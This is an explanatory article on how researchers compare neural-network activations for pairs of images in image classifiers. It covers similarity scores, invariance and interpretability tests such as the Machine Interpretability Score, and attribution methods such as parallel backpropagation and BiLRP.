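# Comparing neuron activations across pairs of images in image classifiers

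## What is compared when two images pass through a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "fireboat", "streetcar" or "seashore". Almost every classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose settings (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. Between the pixels and the final scores, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. To compare activations across a pair of images, researchers run both images through the same network, record the activations for each, and look at which agree and which differ. They do this to learn which properties of a picture change the response of a given part of the network and which do not. They can also use the same records to compare two parts of a network, or two networks, over the same set of images.

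### From pixels to activations

A network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Each unit in a layer is a neuron, and the number it outputs for an image is its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy case. A neuron receives three activations from the previous layer, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and multiplies them by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products add up to 0.666. The neuron then applies a rectifier (ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit"), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The rectifier leaves 0.666 unchanged, but another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a sum of about −3.02 and so outputs 0. In a layer that ends in a rectifier, no activation is negative and many are exactly zero, which affects how to read the similarity scores further on.

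Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a neuron applies the same weights to every small patch of its input. A single image therefore yields a grid of activations for each neuron, called its activation map. Such a neuron is also called a channel, although Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use "neuron" for one position within the map. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) treat "neuron" and "channel" as the same thing in *Convergent Learning*, which is more convenient when the question is what a neuron responds to anywhere in the image.

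The networks that Li and colleagues trained have 96 neurons in the first layer, each with a map of 55 by 55 positions, so one image produces 290,400 activations in that layer alone. The fifth layer has 256 neurons with maps of 13 by 13. The fully connected layers after it have 4,096 neurons each, and each neuron gives one number per image instead of a map.

An activation vector lists the activations of all the neurons in a layer, either at a single position or for the whole image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a study of a convolutional classifier named InceptionV1, uses single positions. Each neuron runs on hundreds of overlapping patches, and each patch has its own vector. Getting one vector per image usually involves pooling, which replaces each neuron's map of activations across positions with one number, either the average or the maximum. Pooling loses information.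 For example, a map with the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 has the same average as one with 2, 2, 2 and 2, although the neuron responded to one small detail in the first image and weakly to everything in the second. Their maxima, 8 and 2, do differ.

The alternative is to keep every position. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) describe two versions in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks. The first joins all of an image's maps into one very long vector. The top left corner of one image is then compared only with the top left corner of the other, so two pictures can look unrelated if an object has moved a little. The second treats each position as if it were a separate image.

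Vision transformers, the other large family of classifiers, first cut the image into square patches. The patches are commonly 16 pixels a side, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a vector, and every later layer updates that vector with information from the other patches, so a vector deep in the network may also reflect distant parts of the image. One can average the patch vectors, but many of these models also have an extra vector, the class token, which collects information from all patches and is used to compute the final scores. Comparisons often use only the class token. Its entries can be negative because the last operation that produces it is not a rectifier.

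### Four comparisons in one table

Suppose a layer has four neurons and applies a rectifier and then pooling, so that each neuron gives one number per picture. Six pictures go through it: beige window blinds (A), a beach with a flat horizon (B), a white picket fence (C), and a copy of each rotated by 90 degrees. The activations are invented, with neurons 1 and 2 responding to horizontal edges, neuron 3 to vertical edges, and neuron 4 to a sandy colour.

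| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blinds) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B (beach) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C (fence) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A turned | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| B turned | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C turned | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest comparison is between one neuron's activations on two images. In the table, neuron 1 outputs 3 for the blinds and 2 for the beach. Whether these count as the same response depends on the neuron's range, so researchers need a rule for deciding. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compares the 64 neurons of a network's last dense layer on pairs of a real image and a fake counterpart. In one of its tests, a neuron counts as activated only if it reaches at least 80% of its highest activation over all the real images. If 5 is the highest value of neuron 1, the threshold is 4, and the neuron counts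 as inactive for both the blinds and the beach. Another test keeps only neurons with an activation above zero on both images of a pair. This makes the remaining numbers easier to compare, but it removes every neuron that is active on only one of the images, and those seem to be the neurons where the two images differ most.

A second comparison is between a whole layer's activations for two images. In the table, this means comparing the row for the blinds, (3, 6, 0, 2), with the row for the beach, (2, 4, 0, 4). The result describes the pair overall but doesn't show which neurons are responsible for it.

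The third comparison uses the same table to compare two neurons on the same images. On images A, B and C, neuron 1 has activations of 3, 2 and 0, and neuron 2 has activations of 6, 4 and 0. Their activations differ on every image that activates them but are perfectly correlated. Neurons 1 and 3 show nearly the opposite pattern.

The last comparison also uses two neurons, but gives them corresponding images instead of identical ones. Neuron 1 has activations 3, 2, 0 on the upright pictures, and neuron 3 has activations 3, 2, 0 on turned copies of those pictures, in the same order. The two neurons respond in the same way to different orientations, which a comparison on the upright pictures alone would have missed. The corresponding images can also be mirror images, or the same scene in two lightings. Neuron 4 is a simpler case because its activation does not change when a picture is turned.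 This invariance to rotation already appears in the comparison of one neuron on two images.

### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

For whole rows or columns one needs a score. Two are standard, and both take two lists of *n* numbers, *v* and *w*. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the lists as directions in space:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k w_k}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k^2}}$$

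Pearson correlation first subtracts from each list its own average, written with a bar:

$$r(v,w)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (v_k-\bar v)(w_k-\bar w)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (v_k-\bar v)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k-\bar w)^2}}$$

Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation both run from −1 to 1, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that they are equal when both lists of activations average zero. With rectified activations, the averages are almost never zero. For the blinds and the beach, the cosine is 38 / (7 × 6), or about 0.90, and the Pearson correlation is 0.73. For the blinds and the fence, which share no active neuron, the cosine is 0 and the correlation is −0.73. Rectified activations are never negative, so their cosine cannot fall below 0, and a cosine of 0.5 may be ordinary for two unrelated pictures.

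What *k* indexes matters more than which formula is used. For a fixed pair of images, *k* runs across neurons, and the score measures how similarly the layer responds to the two images. For a fixed pair of neurons, *k* runs across images (and, in a convolutional layer, across positions too), and the score measures how similarly the neurons respond over that set of images. Cosine similarity is often used for pairs of images. For pairs of neurons, Li and colleagues chose Pearson correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations, so neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of exactly 1 even though one is always double the other. These pairings are only conventions, and Pearson correlation is also used for images. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, which compares networks with the visual brain, computes it across response patterns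 for every pair among 96 images. A correlation of 0.8 reported without saying what *k* indexes could therefore describe either two images or two neurons.

"Centring" has the same ambiguity. Pearson correlation between two images subtracts each image's average activation over the neurons. Many published measures instead start by subtracting each neuron's average over the images. Only the second corrects for a neuron that is strongly active for every image, which would otherwise raise the score of every pair.

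### Where these comparisons come from

Physiologists compared the responses of single cells to different pictures long before anyone could do the same with artificial networks. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of cats, and the cells did not respond to spots of light and dark. Then they slid a black dot into the instrument and the cell "went off like a machine gun", according to *The life of the cortical column*. They went on to discover cells that respond most to a bar at one particular orientation, and began publishing this work in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959). This is selectivity, a strong response to some content and a weak one to the rest. They also described complex cells, whose responses depend much less on where the bar lies, an early case of invariance. *Receptive fields and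 functional architecture of monkey striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968) reported both simple and complex cells in monkeys.

The best-known later cases come from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a procedure in which the patient first looks at about 100 pictures, six times each, and the researchers then show other pictures of whatever made a cell fire. One cell responded to seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 other pictures. Selectivity and invariance need separate tests. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, for example, 314 cells responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the written name of its subject.

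Comparing trained networks raised a new difficulty, since neuron 5 in one network need not correspond to neuron 5 in another. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) avoided this problem when comparing small networks that sorted 627 light spectra into five colours. For each network, they measured the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs, then correlated these distances between networks. For networks trained on the same input format from different random starting weights, the correlations were above 0.87. Neuroscientists arrived at the same method under the name representational similarity analysis (*Representational similarity analysis*, 2008), also because it removes the need to match individual units between brain and model. Li and colleagues instead tried to match individual neurons across four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large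 collection of labelled photographs. They coined the term "convergent learning" for when separately trained networks end up with similar features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also matches individual neurons, by default pairing two only if each is the other's closest match.

### Three claims inside "shared pattern"

Two images can produce the same activation in a neuron, or similar vectors in a layer. This match is easily mistaken for proof that the same content in both images produced the response, and that the response affects the classifier's decision in the same way both times.

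Two images can activate the same neuron for different reasons. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell also fired for a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, even though Aniston was not in the image. The problem is worse in classifiers, where a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of content. A layer can also represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features then overlap on the same neurons, so one activation can have several explanations. Comparing whole layers is no safer than comparing single neurons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings about how closely networks resemble primate vision could come from wrong inferences about mechanism drawn from similarity scores.

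A neuron can activate equally for two images but influence the classifier's output differently for each. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* estimates influence by multiplying an activation by the rate at which a class score rises when that activation rises. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, one cluster of activations corresponds to windows. It strongly supports the class "fireboat" and supports "streetcar" even more strongly. Photographs of a fireboat and a streetcar could therefore both produce this activation because they contain windows, while the classifier tells them apart by other features (water in one, buildings in the other).

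Activations can be large in both images and still have no effect on the class scores. Zhou and Klindt (2026) separate the part of an activation vector that affects the final scores from the part that the scoring step cancels out, in *Complete or Sparse*, a theoretical paper on what classifiers learn. In the invented table, for example, if a class score gives neuron 1 a weight of 2 and neuron 2 a weight of −1, their contributions cancel for all six pictures, however active both neurons are.

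Klabunde and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers deleted components of a network's activations. One popular similarity score still rated the damaged version as highly similar to the original after accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. Finding out whether a network uses an activation requires changing the activation and observing the output. In an experiment that Feucht and Bau describe, researchers set a single "snow" neuron in a scene classifier to zero, and accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10 percent.

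## What do one neuron's responses to two images show?

In the invented table, neuron 4 outputs 2 for both the window blinds and their turned copy, but so would a neuron that outputs 2 for every picture. Telling the two neurons apart requires a picture with different content, such as the picket fence, for which neuron 4 outputs 0.

### Similar pairs test invariance, dissimilar pairs test selectivity

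A similar pair, such as a picture and its rotated copy, tests invariance, meaning whether a neuron's response stays the same under a particular change. A dissimilar pair tests selectivity, meaning whether the response depends on content at all. A neuron can easily pass either test without being useful for recognition. A neuron with a constant output passes every invariance test. A neuron that fires only for one exact photograph passes every selectivity test, but it would stop firing if the camera moved slightly, so it could not help to recognise anything in a new picture.

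A single pair of images can disprove that a neuron is invariant, but cannot prove it. Neuron 1 outputs 3 for the blinds and 0 for the turned blinds, so it is not invariant to this rotation. Equal outputs are weaker evidence, and they are no evidence when both are zero. Neuron 4 outputs 0 for both the upright and the turned fence, so there is no response that rotation could have changed. A test of invariance therefore has to start from images that activate the neuron.

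Claims about selectivity have a different weakness because they depend on which other images the researchers tested. For instance, the Jennifer Aniston cell would have looked more selective than it was if the set had not included a picture of Lisa Kudrow.

### An invariance score that also requires selectivity

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, combine both requirements in one number. They first decide when a neuron counts as firing, by giving each neuron its own threshold, set so that the neuron exceeds it on 1% of random inputs. (Neurons in their networks can output negative numbers, and a very low output may signal a feature just as a very high one does, so they sometimes flip the sign first.) Then they collect inputs that activate the neuron almost as strongly as possible and make transformed versions of each, for example by rotating it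 a little. The local firing rate *L* is the share of these transformed versions on which the neuron fires. The global firing rate *G* is the share of random inputs on which it fires. The invariance score *S* is the ratio of the two:

$$L=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\;\frac{1}{|T(z)|}\sum_{x\in T(z)} f(x),\qquad\qquad S=\frac{L}{G}$$

Here *Z* is the set of strongly activating inputs, *T(z)* is the set of transformed versions of input *z*, and *f(x)* is 1 if the neuron fires on *x* and 0 otherwise.

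Suppose five pictures strongly activate a neuron, and each has 20 rotated copies. If the neuron fires on 40 of these 100 copies, *L* is 40%, and with *G* at 1%, the score is 40. A neuron that responds almost only to a few exact pictures might fire on 2 of the copies and score 2. When *G* is 1%, the score equals the local firing rate in percent, so it cannot exceed 100. A neuron with a constant output cannot fire on exactly 1% of inputs, because any threshold makes it fire always or never. If it always fires, its score is 100% divided by 100%, or 1.

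The networks in this study learned from unlabelled images and were not classifiers. One family, autoencoders, learned to reproduce their input. The researchers tested the networks on striped patterns and on natural video. In the video test, the transformed versions of an image patch were the patches at the same place up to five frames earlier or later. At 60 frames per second, this covered only about a twelfth of a second in each direction.

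The second layer of a convolutional network looked almost perfectly invariant when the researchers shifted the stripes, with a score of 95.3. It looked mostly not invariant to sideways movement in natural video, where it scored 23.0, or to rotation in depth, where the camera films an object from a new angle and the score was 19.3. Calling a neuron "invariant" therefore means little unless we also name the change, its size and the kind of image.

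A high score also doesn't mean a person would recognise what the neuron responds to. Among the single-layer autoencoders, the best network scored 32.41, and its neurons resembled edge detectors. A network trained without the usual penalties to encourage small weights and sparse activations still scored 25.88, although such networks learned fine, high-frequency patterns instead of clean edges.

To score a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues average only the top-scoring neurons, using the top 20% in one set of experiments. A useful network might have some neurons for what an object is and others for where it is, and the neurons for where it is should not be invariant to position. Averaging over all neurons would lower the network's score for having them.

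The same logic works for a whole layer. The invariance score in *Learning robust visual representations* compares a layer's activations for an image with those for altered copies of it, then normalises by how similar the activations are for unrelated images. Dividing by *G* does the same for a single neuron. Both methods use unrelated images to judge how much agreement is remarkable.

### Can people predict which image activates a neuron?

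The invariance score requires a change that researchers can produce or film, such as a shift or a rotation, so it cannot show that a neuron responds to, say, dogs' ears. Researchers usually look for such features by examining the neuron's top-activating images and guessing what they have in common. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) turned this guessing into an experiment with right and wrong answers.

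In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one neuron of InceptionV1, with strongly activating images on one side of the screen and weakly activating ones on the other. In the standard version, there were nine of each. Two new photographs, the query images, appeared in the middle. One activated the neuron strongly and the other weakly. The participant had to pick the strongly activating one, which guessing would get right 50% of the time, and rate their confidence from 1 to 3.

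Photographs helped participants more than synthetic reference images, which researchers make by adjusting an image's pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Participants were right in 92% of trials with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, and were close to chance with no references. They also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Many researchers at the time had expected synthetic images to isolate what a neuron responds to, and Borowski and colleagues included photographs only as a baseline. The first experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 had the same result. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't.

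Accuracy was 73% with only one strongly activating reference photograph, and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. A single image has many properties that could explain the neuron's strong response, and further images rule some of them out.

A participant can answer correctly without working out what the neuron responds to. They may recognise a common theme in the weak references, spot it in one query image and choose the other. They may also choose a photograph because it shows the same category of object as the references, even if the neuron responds to something else in it. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants had found the correct image, and could not explain why.

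Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same test on nine networks, collecting over 130,000 responses on 767 neurons from more than 1,900 online participants. About 30 people judged each neuron. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Participants scored about 80% with photographs on all nine networks, and did slightly worse on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer than on GoogLeNet. The researchers had thought that larger networks might be easier to understand, partly because they have more neurons to spread their features over.

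People would reach 80% accuracy if they knew the answer in only 60% of trials and guessed in the rest. The trials were also the easiest possible, since the query images came from the two extremes of each neuron's range.

### Replacing the people with a similarity model

The 2023 experiment cost at least $12,000 and covered a tiny fraction of the neurons in nine networks. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that solves the same task by comparing pictures (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*). They named the resulting measure the Machine Interpretability Score.

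1. For one neuron, find the 200 images in ImageNet's training set with the highest activations and the 200 with the lowest. Of each 200, keep 20 as query images and use the other 180 as references.
2. Build 20 tasks. Each has a strong query image *q*⁺, a weak query image *q*⁻, nine strong references *E*⁺ and nine weak references *E*⁻.
3. Use an image-similarity model, a program that gives a number for how alike two pictures look, to compare each query image with each reference. Average over the nine references in a set to get *s(q, E)*.
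4. For each query image, subtract its similarity to the weak references from its similarity to the strong ones. Then subtract the weak query's result from the strong query's result.
5. Turn this difference into a probability *p* of choosing correctly, and average *p* over the 20 tasks.

As a formula, the probability for one task is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\,\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-))-(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

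where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number *z* into one between 0 and 1, and α controls how quickly *p* moves away from 0.5.

For example, suppose the strong query has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.35 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.25. The weak query has 0.30 and 0.45, a difference of −0.15, so the bracket is 0.40. Zimmermann and colleagues give α as 0.16, but this seems to be a divisor. Their similarity model, DreamSim, outputs cosine similarities, so the bracket can't exceed 4. Multiplying by 0.16 would therefore limit *p* to about 0.65, but the reported scores go up to 0.99. Dividing 0.40 by 0.16 gives 2.5, and *p* is about 0.92. If each query had been equally similar to both sets of references, *p* would have been 0.5.

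Across all the neurons that people judged in 2023, the correlation between the program's scores and the human scores was 0.80. In a simulation, the highest possible correlation was about 0.82, because each human score is based on about 30 answers and so varies somewhat by chance. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

A correlation with existing data could be partly a coincidence, so the researchers also used the score to make predictions. In GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and ran the human test on them with 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring neurons, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen ones. I find no reason in these results to doubt that the score predicts what people would answer.

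The score inherits the limits of the similarity model. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had already automated the test with an older model, LPIPS, but the automated test matched human answers reasonably well only in the early layers of a ResNet-50. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) compared similarity models directly in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, an earlier version of their paper. For single neurons, the correlation with people was about 0.5 with LPIPS, 0.70 with DISTS and 0.80 with DreamSim. For averages over whole networks, all three reached about 0.98, so a similarity model can agree well with people about networks but poorly about single neurons.

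A low score may therefore mean that the images that strongly activate the neuron have nothing in common, or that they share something the similarity model does not capture. DreamSim gives one number for two whole images, so it probably underrates neurons that respond to a small detail in otherwise varied scenes.

The result also depends on how the program combines the similarities to the references. Consider a polysemantic neuron whose strong references are five cats and four cars, and a query image of a cat with a similarity of 0.8 to each cat and 0.2 to each car. The Machine Interpretability Score uses the average, which is 0.53. Klindt and colleagues use the highest similarity, which is 0.8, so the cars don't lower the result.

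High scores also need careful interpretation, because whether people can guess a neuron's response is evidently separate from how much the neuron helps the classifier. An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, apparently because many of its neurons responded to colour. The score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving. Across 835 networks and more than 70 million neurons, more accurate classifiers also tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

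*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a neuron's example images into vectors that represent their meaning, then uses the vectors to compute two scores. The "clarity" score measures how easy it is to see the images' common theme, and the "polysemanticity" score measures whether they contain several distinct themes. Together, the scores distinguish the cat-and-car neuron from one whose images have no theme. The paper also reports user studies that checked these measures against human perception.

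The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's usefulness as how much it raises the accuracy of people's predictions. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, the photographs raised accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points, from close to 50% without reference images.

### What top-activating images leave out

All of these tests rely on the ends of a neuron's activation range. The Machine Interpretability Score uses 400 images per neuron out of more than a million, or less than 0.04%. The invariance score starts from inputs that activate the neuron almost maximally. Neither measures how the neuron responds to the images in between.

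How much this matters depends on the neuron. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) ranked images by how strongly they activated neurons in a classifier named VGG-M. For some neurons, activation fell steeply after the first few images, while others were active for almost all images and had nearly flat curves. The top nine images are special when the curve is steep, but when it is flat, hundreds of images activate the neuron almost equally, and a slightly different dataset would have produced a different nine. Choosing the nine "weakest" images is a similar problem in layers with a rectifier, because the choice is arbitrary if thousands of images give exactly zero.

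Selectivity scores can have the same gap. Rafegas and colleagues compute a class selectivity index from a neuron's top images, using at most 100 and only those that reach at least 70% of the neuron's maximum. The index is (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of images and *M* is the smallest number of classes that accounts for a set share of their total activation. It is 1 when a single class is enough.

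Suppose a neuron's maximum activation is 10, its top 100 images all show ladybirds, and red mushrooms bring it to 6. The index is 1, and a gallery of top images would contain only ladybirds. But the next layer multiplies an activation of 6 by the same weight as an activation of 10. If mushrooms are more common than ladybirds in the classifier's input, more of the neuron's total effect on the next layer may come from mushrooms. Comparing a ladybird with a mushroom would reveal the neuron's response to mushrooms, but comparing a ladybird with an empty road would not.

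Experiments with less extreme images suggest that the easy version of the test makes the explanations look better than they are. Human scores fell sharply from about 80% when Zimmermann and colleagues made the 2023 task harder. Klindt and colleagues found a similar decline with their automated version of the task, using three different definitions of image similarity.

Part of this decline is unavoidable, because two images with activations of 6 and 5 are harder to rank than two with 10 and 0, even for someone who understands the neuron perfectly. A fairer test would lower both activations while keeping the gap between them fixed, for instance from 10 and 7 to 6 and 3. If accuracy still fell, the likely reason would be that the theme of the top images does not describe the neuron's weaker responses.

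## Which neurons and image regions make two images alike to a network?

A layer can have thousands of neurons, too many to examine one at a time. If two images have similar activation vectors, researchers can instead trace the similarity score back to the neurons that produced it, and then to the regions of each image that activated those neurons.

### Each neuron's share of the cosine

Because cosine similarity adds up one product per neuron before dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, it is a sum with one term per neuron:

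$$\cos(a,b)=\sum_{k} c_k,\qquad c_k=\frac{a_k\,b_k}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the activation vectors of the two images, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose a layer of four neurons outputs (5, 1, 0, 2) for one image and (5, 0, 3, 0) for another. Only neuron 1 is active for both images, so it contributes the entire dot product, 5 × 5 = 25. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors, √30 and √34, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.78.

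The other three neurons have terms of zero but still lower the score, because their activations make the vectors longer. Without them, the cosine would be 1. A list of terms therefore shows which neurons make two images alike but not which ones make them different. Finding those requires looking at the differences between the activations.

### Subtracting each neuron's average

The score of 0.78 is misleading if neuron 1 outputs 5 for every image. Suppose that over a large reference set of images, the four neurons have average activations of 5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Centring subtracts these averages from both vectors before computing the cosine:

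| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| Second image | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | |
| Term | 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| First image, centred | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | |
| Second image, centred | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | |
| Term after centring | 0 | −0.07 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.95 |

The cosine falls to −0.95 because neuron 1 no longer contributes and each of the other neurons is above its average for one image and below it for the other. The two images looked alike only because neuron 1 responds to every image.

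Activations should be centred when the aim is to find what two images share that other images lack. The images used to compute the averages should also be reported, because the choice of reference set can greatly change the result. Suppose neuron 1 responds to fur and the reference set contains only furry animals, so that its average is 5. If we add enough landscapes to lower this average to 2 and the other averages stay the same, the cosine for the same two images becomes 0.45. A reference set of only the two images being compared always gives −1, unless their vectors are identical, because the average is halfway between the two vectors and the centred vectors therefore point in opposite directions.

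Centring also changes what a positive term means. If a neuron's average activation is 1 and it outputs 0 for both images, its centred activations are both −1, and their product is positive. The images then count as more alike because both lack what the neuron responds to. This may be useful information, but it can't be traced to anything in either image.

### Parallel backpropagation

A similarity score can also be restricted to the neurons that matter for one particular response. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) did this in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* to study why some objects strongly activate regions of the macaque brain that generally respond more to bodies than to objects. Their method takes a picture of such an object, finds a picture of a body that is similar in the relevant respects, and highlights what the two pictures share.

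The comparison uses a ResNet-50, an artificial network that serves as a model of the brain. It was trained on ImageNet, with extra training to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The method has five steps.

1. Run pictures of bodies through the network and record the activations of a late layer at one position. Find a weight *u* for each neuron so that the weighted sum of activations predicts how strongly one recording site in the brain responds. A penalty during fitting pushes most of the weights towards zero.
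2. Define a similarity for this recording site by multiplying every activation by its weight before computing the cosine:

$$s(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k (u_k a_k)(u_k b_k)}{\lVert u\odot a\rVert\,\lVert u\odot b\rVert}$$

   The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry.

3. Choose a reference image, which is the picture of a body with the highest similarity *s* to the object.
4. Split *s* into one term per neuron, as with the ordinary cosine. The term for neuron *k*, written β*ₖ*, is large only if the neuron is active for both images and has a large weight.
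5. For each neuron, calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change its activation. This is the neuron's gradient, which backpropagation computes by working from the neuron back to the pixels. Smooth each gradient, scale it to a length of 1, multiply it by β*ₖ* and add up the results. Doing this for both images, with the same β*ₖ*, gives two pixel maps.

Suppose an object has activations (2, 2, 4, 9), a body has (2, 4, 2, 0), and the weights are (2, 1, 1, 0). The ordinary cosine is only 0.40, mainly because neuron 4 responds strongly to the object and not at all to the body. But the recording site's response does not depend on neuron 4, so the weighted similarity leaves it out and is 0.89, with 0.44 from neuron 1 and 0.22 each from neurons 2 and 3. The pixels that affect neuron 1 will therefore count most in both maps.

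The β terms remove two problems with a plain gradient of the predicted response, which would be simpler to use. The plain gradient doesn't account for the second image, and it can highlight pixels that would activate a neuron if they changed, even though the neuron is inactive in the current image.

Lappe and colleagues prove that neither map can have a total length greater than *s*, so images with little in common produce faint maps. The proof requires activations that are never negative, as in layers with a rectifier. The proof would fail if the activations were centred, because positive and negative terms could then cancel in *s* while the maps stayed strong.

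The researchers recorded responses to 475 pictures of a computer-generated monkey in different poses, then used the fitted models to choose test objects from a collection of 6,857. The models had learned only from bodies, but their predictions for objects correlated significantly with the recorded responses at about 94% of sites in one region and 95% in the other. This is good evidence that some of the same visual features drive the responses to bodies and objects.

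In the maps, the shared features were mostly body parts. Long parts of objects matched arms and shoulders, and other objects matched tails, heads or torsos. Some sites responded to stubby objects, which matched crouching monkeys, although earlier work had described these cells as preferring "spiky" objects. The maps could also highlight different parts of the same object for different sites, such as a part resembling a leg for one site and a part resembling a torso for another. Some strongly activating objects had no close match among the bodies, and their maps were faint, as the proof predicts.

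The published examples were selected from sites where the model predicted responses to objects relatively well. Each site also picked up the activity of several cells at once, so a body and an object could in principle have activated different cells at the same electrode. The maps could also highlight a shared feature that lowers the response, because β*ₖ* contains the square of *uₖ*, so a negative weight counts as much as a positive weight of the same size.

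Lappe and colleagues also propose the method for artificial vision systems, and they tested it on six artificial neurons they built to prefer particular categories. For a neuron in a trained network's fully connected layer, the obvious choice for *u* is the neuron's weights on the previous layer. This requires no fitting, and the only model involved is the network itself. However, the fitting penalty discourages large weights on neurons that do not help predict the response, and a trained network's own weights may not be constrained in this way. A neuron that is active for every image could dominate both maps, so it would be sensible to compare the β terms with those of unrelated image pairs.

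### BiLRP links regions in pairs

Parallel backpropagation produces a separate map for each image. If it highlights an eye and an ear in both, the maps do not show whether the eye in one image is matched with the eye or the ear in the other. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) presents BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. BiLRP measures similarity as the dot product of the two images' activation vectors, which is the cosine before dividing by the vectors' lengths.

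BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a way of tracing a neuron's activation back to the image. LRP divides the activation among the neurons in the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP does this for every neuron in the chosen layer and for both images. If *Lₖ(p)* is the share of neuron *k*'s activation that goes to region *p* of the first image, and *L′ₖ(q)* is the share that goes to region *q* of the second, the link between the two regions is

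$$R_{pq}=\sum_k L_k(p)\,L'_k(q)$$

Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for both images. In the first, LRP assigns 4 to an eye and 1 to the background. In the second, it assigns 3 to an eye and 2 to an ear. The links from this neuron are 12 for eye and eye, 8 for eye and ear, 3 for background and eye, and 2 for background and ear. They add up to 25, the neuron's product in the cosine calculation. BiLRP therefore takes each neuron's term and spreads it over pairs of regions. (The totals match exactly only in networks without biases, which are fixed amounts that a neuron adds to its weighted sum.)

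A single neuron links every region that activates it in one image to every region that activates it in the other, so in this example it also links the eye to the ear. The links become specific only when they are summed over many neurons that respond to different features.

Eberle and colleagues first tested BiLRP on a task where they knew the correct answer. They trained a small network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so the true links were those between matching digits. BiLRP recovered these links more accurately than three simpler methods, including one based on plain gradients.

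They then applied it to VGG-16, an image classifier, using the last layer of features before the classification stage. To reduce computing time, they first compressed the layer's activations into 100 random combinations. The result still shows which regions are linked, but no longer shows individual neurons.

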